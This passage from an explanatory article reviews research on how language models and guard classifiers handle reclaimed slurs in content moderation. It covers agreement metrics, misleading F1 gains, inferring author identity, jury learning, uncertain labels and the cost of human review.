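Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving models earlier moderation decisions instead of rules. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with typical examples of each violation as with the full policy, but it cost nearly three times as much. When models were shown the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, they flagged too much, especially as "rude". Teaching a model about reclaimed slurs by example could cause the same problem, because the nearest match to a friendly greeting may be a removed post with the same word.

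The study did not compare communities. Posts from government agencies and news outlets contain little slang, so a model that never flags these posts could still flag every reclaimed slur.

### Defining reclamation

Chance and Chang tested reclaimed slurs using the 300 posts with three slurs from the *IYKYK* study. They used the community labelers' majority answer to decide whether each use was reclaimed, and about 59% were. They compared four moderation systems (omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) with four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and used Perspective API as a baseline.

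They measured agreement with the community majority by Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they observed (pₒ) with the agreement that chance would produce (pₑ):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a model calls half of the posts reclaimed. It would match the majority by chance on 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 50% of them. Kappa is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30 if the model matches on 65%, and −0.10 if it matches on 45%.

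Those two values are the lowest and highest that Chance and Chang found for any system when they pooled the three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, scored 0.04. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and omni-moderation did better, both when given definitions.

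WildGuard did worst, with an accuracy of 37%. It flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly all the derogatory uses, much as a blocklist would. However, its developers built it to judge requests to AI assistants, and Chance and Chang used its verdict on whether a "request" was harmful. A greeting between friends is not a request, so the result is better evidence of how WildGuard performs on social media posts than of how well it does its intended job.

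Other choices by Chance and Chang also affect the scores. They counted an "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", although a post can be unsafe for other reasons, such as sexual content. This probably made little difference, because the model's "unsafe" verdicts were nearly all for hate. The reference labels may matter more. Chance and Chang treated a use as derogatory if most labelers saw no reclamation in it, but some posts used the words in unrelated senses, such as the b-word for a dog. A system that correctly classified such a post as not derogatory would be marked wrong.

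The results for omni-moderation are hard to interpret because the study reports written explanations from it, but according to OpenAI's documentation the model returns only scores. The general models are also old (GPT-4o and Gemma 2 date from 2024). The systems in the Bluesky test might do better, but nobody has yet run them on these posts.

### Why a higher score did not mean better judgment

Chance and Chang then added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. For ShieldGemma, they stated in its policy that reclaimed language does not break the rule. F1 for the "reclaimed" category rose for ShieldGemma, GPT-4o, omni-moderation and Gemma 2, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not use the definitions because their output formats do not change with the prompt.

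The rise in ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64 may not mean that it got better at classifying the posts. In this invented example, with 177 reclaimed and 123 derogatory posts, two programs that label posts at random get the same two scores.

| | Calls 36% of posts reclaimed | Calls 70% of posts reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed posts found | 64 of 177 | 124 of 177 |
| Derogatory posts called reclaimed | 44 of 123 | 86 of 123 |
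| Precision | 59% | 59% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The second program is no better at telling the posts apart. It only labels posts "reclaimed" more often, and most of the posts are reclaimed. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would score 0.74.

ShieldGemma's scores suggest that something similar happened. The added statement lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger drop for reclaimed uses could mean the statement helped a little. But for the n-word the drops were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the score fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). A platform could have got much the same effect by raising the threshold, and either change would also make it miss more abuse.

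Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their classifications. The explanations repeated terms such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the prompt with definitions, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. A moderator might read such an explanation as evidence that the model had applied the policy carefully.

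The longer prompt also told the general models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the labelers had done. The shorter prompt left the author's identity open, so models given that prompt were judging posts on a different basis from the labelers. Some of the gain for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 may therefore come from the instruction about the author rather than the definitions, and a platform could not honestly give that instruction without knowing who wrote the post.

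### Adding information about the speaker

Platforms already have a lot of information about authors. An example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts along with the content being moderated. Researchers have to run the same system with and without this information to find out whether it helps with reclaimed slurs.

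*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed uses of LGBTQ+ terms. The organizers collected 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English. Five native speakers judged whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. Nineteen teams entered. In one task, their systems received only the text of each post. In the other, which covered Italian and Spanish, they also received the author's bio.

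Bios helped less than the organizers expected. Of the 24 systems scored in both tasks, including the organizers' own baselines, 15 did worse with the bios. The largest gain was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest loss was 0.15. The team with the largest loss blamed bios such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", which don't show whether someone is gay.

The way posts were selected may also have made bios less useful than they would be elsewhere. The organizers searched for posts with words such as "pride", "rainbow" and "queer", so many reclaimed uses came with a clue in the text. In Italian, the term alone was often enough to predict the label. One altered spelling of a slur appeared only in reclaimed posts, and 451 of the 456 test examples with "trans" were not reclaimed. A system could do well on such data by learning which words go with which label. The speaker's identity might add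 more in the group chat, where the greeting contains no word like "pride".

English was the hardest language, and systems did worse on reclaimed posts than their headline scores suggest. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.62, the fifth-best English result. This score averages an F1 of 0.93 for posts that were not reclaimed and 0.31 for those that were. The paper's percentages imply that the system found 19 of 59 reclaimed posts and wrongly labelled 45 other posts as reclaimed. Not every missed post would be wrongly flagged, because the competition's "not reclaimed" label covers neutral mentions as well as abuse.

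### Guessing who belongs to the community

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) went further in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* and tried to infer whether a tweet's author was LGBTQ+. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 guess this from each tweet and bio, then trained one model to reproduce the guesses and another to detect hate in the text. They combined the two models, using a learned setting to determine how much weight each had for a given post.

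The combined system did not beat a simpler one that received the same tweets and bios without the guesses. The table shows macro-F1, averaged over five training runs for the development results. The official results are for the team's better run and the organizers' baseline.

| Test | Simpler system | With inferred membership |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, development data | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Spanish, development data | 0.67 | 0.64 |
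| Italian, official test | 0.898 | 0.856 |
| Spanish, official test | 0.697 | 0.695 |

The differences on the development data were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the guesses did harm. But they did not improve a system that already had the bio.

In one of its serious errors, the system classified a tweet as reclaimed even though the user wished that the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay men and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the signal about the user may sometimes have outweighed openly hostile text, and that the training data contained too few hostile uses of certain words.

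DeepSeek marked about 40% of the Italian examples as coming from LGBTQ+ authors. Nobody asked the authors, so the accuracy of these guesses is unknown. Even a fairly accurate model would misclassify many people on a large platform. Suppose 50,000 of a million users belong to a community, and a model classifies 80% of members and 80% of everyone else correctly. It would mark 40,000 members and 190,000 other people as members. If the platform gave only the people marked as members the benefit of the doubt, about five in six of them would be outsiders, and 10,000 members would not receive it.

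A list of users' presumed sexual orientation is also dangerous, because hackers could steal it or a government that punishes homosexuality could demand it. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the guesses only for training and did not report on individuals, but a deployed system would still have to compute something similar for every author it judged. Meta has declined to guess its users' membership in protected groups, partly avoiding this risk.

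Letting users declare which groups they belong to would avoid the guessing, but anyone can lie. If a rainbow flag in a bio made a filter more lenient, people who wanted to abuse gay users would have a reason to add one. Users who are not open about their sexuality could not safely claim the same leniency, even for a message to friends who know.

A platform could also consider the relationship between the people in a conversation, which is less intrusive than recording anyone's orientation. It could check whether the recipient follows the author, replies warmly or reports the message. The studies here did not test this. Majumdar and colleagues judged each post without the surrounding conversation, which they name as a limitation, particularly for deciding what is rude.

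### Choosing whose judgments count

Even with full information about the speaker, a platform needs a standard for what to remove, and the members who labeled the *IYKYK* posts often disagreed with each other. Most classifiers learn only from the majority label, which discards the minority's answers. A developer can instead train a model to predict the share of labelers who would call a comment toxic, such as 40%. That share shows how much labelers disagree, but not which labelers hold which view.

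Jury learning helps by letting a classifier's operator choose whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each labeler in a dataset would rate a new comment. The operator chooses the jury's makeup, for instance six men and six women, divided evenly among four racial groups. The software draws labelers who fit that description, predicts each one's rating and combines the ratings into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries, so the operator can see how often a different draw would have changed the result.

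Suppose 20% of gay labelers and 70% of other labelers would remove the group-chat greeting. If gay people make up 5% of the labelers, about 68% of all labelers would remove it, and a classifier trained on the majority label would learn to flag it. With the same labels but a jury that is half gay, the expected share of jurors who would remove it is 45%, so the greeting would usually stay up.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the dataset's labelers, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

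So the choice of jury matters, and the software can predict individual opinions better than a single majority verdict does. But a changed decision is not necessarily a better one, and the 14% does not measure how many harmless posts the new juries would have spared. The jurors' votes are also predictions. If a dataset has few non-binary labelers, a jury with many non-binary seats relies repeatedly on the same few people, and on guesses about how they would react to slang they never rated.

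Jury learning also doesn't specify who picks the jury. A platform could pick jurors who would approve the decisions it already makes. If a community picked its own jury, it would first have to decide who belongs to the community and which members should judge. For example, the trans interviewee who felt like an outsider to the f-word might not want to serve on a jury that judges its use.

A community could also write its own policy for a language model to apply. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that this may weaken the community's control. Volunteer moderators learn local norms by applying the rules and debating hard cases, and would get less practice if a model did the work. They might also reword their rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that users cannot get around it. The model's developer can also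 override the community's instructions, because the developer's take priority.

These arguments are about what could happen, and Neumann and colleagues do not test them on a real community. A volunteer group that cannot keep up with its reports might gain more from the help than it loses in practice. But the Bluesky study supports the underlying concern that a written rule can be interpreted in more than one way. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 received the same policy and sometimes cited different parts of it to reach different verdicts. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, they reached only fair agreement (a kappa of 0.27).

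### An uncertain label

Some posts may have no correct label that a classifier can find. A system could mark these as uncertain instead of forcing a choice, as Qwen3Guard does with its "controversial" label. The operator chooses whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the "controversial" label was assigned. The developers split their training data into two halves. On each half they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned toward "safe" and the other toward "unsafe". Both models then labeled the other half, and any item on which their labels differed was marked "controversial".

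The label therefore marks content near the boundary between two models' verdicts, which people may or may not disagree about. If both models learned that the f-word means abuse, both would classify the greeting as unsafe, and the label would not apply. Yadav's audit of a different moderation model found the same weakness, as the model's uncertainty was hardly related to human disagreement.

The best mode also varies from test to test. The largest version of Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but 76.0 and 91.4 respectively on the Aegis safety dataset. Qwen Team report an average of 90.0 for English prompts, but this uses the better mode for each of seven tests, and a platform has to choose a mode before it knows which will do better. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard,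 an older guard model with only two labels.

### Sending posts to a person

An uncertain label is more useful if it leads to human review, which OpenAI's guide recommends for ambiguous cases, especially where regions or languages differ. Chance and Chang instead propose that a person review any post whose meaning depends on the speaker, however confident the model is. This would catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, which Qwen3Guard's label can miss, but it would also give reviewers many posts that a model could have handled.

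Community judgement takes a lot of labor. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, contain a slur that some community has reclaimed. At two minutes per post, one person's judgement on each would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Having three community members judge each post, so that no single opinion decided it, would take more than 62 shifts. At the prices in the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5 could judge the same posts against a full policy for about $60.

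Small staff shortages also cause long delays. With 20 shifts instead of 21, reviewers would finish 4,800 posts a day, and the backlog would grow by 200 posts a day. After 24 days, a new post would wait a full day. Hiding posts while they wait would in effect remove a harmless greeting until the conversation is over, while leaving them up would expose the target of real abuse to it for a day. A platform could reduce both harms by showing the post to people already in the conversation and keeping it out of recommendations.

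Tonneau and colleagues estimate that human review would cost a small share of Twitter's revenue, so a large company can probably afford it. But their estimate covers removing hate in general, and reviewers who know a particular dialect or community may be harder to find. Neumann and colleagues note that human moderators already spend most of their time on edge cases, appeals and labeling training data. They argue that models should only assist people with moderation decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for a mistake.

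Reviewers also make mistakes. Three of the five Arabic-speaking moderators wrongly ruled against a post even though its caption explained that it was reclaiming slurs. Reviewers need time, a record of earlier decisions and the surrounding conversation. A reviewer who sees only the text of the group-chat greeting can't tell whether it came from a friend any better than the classifier could.
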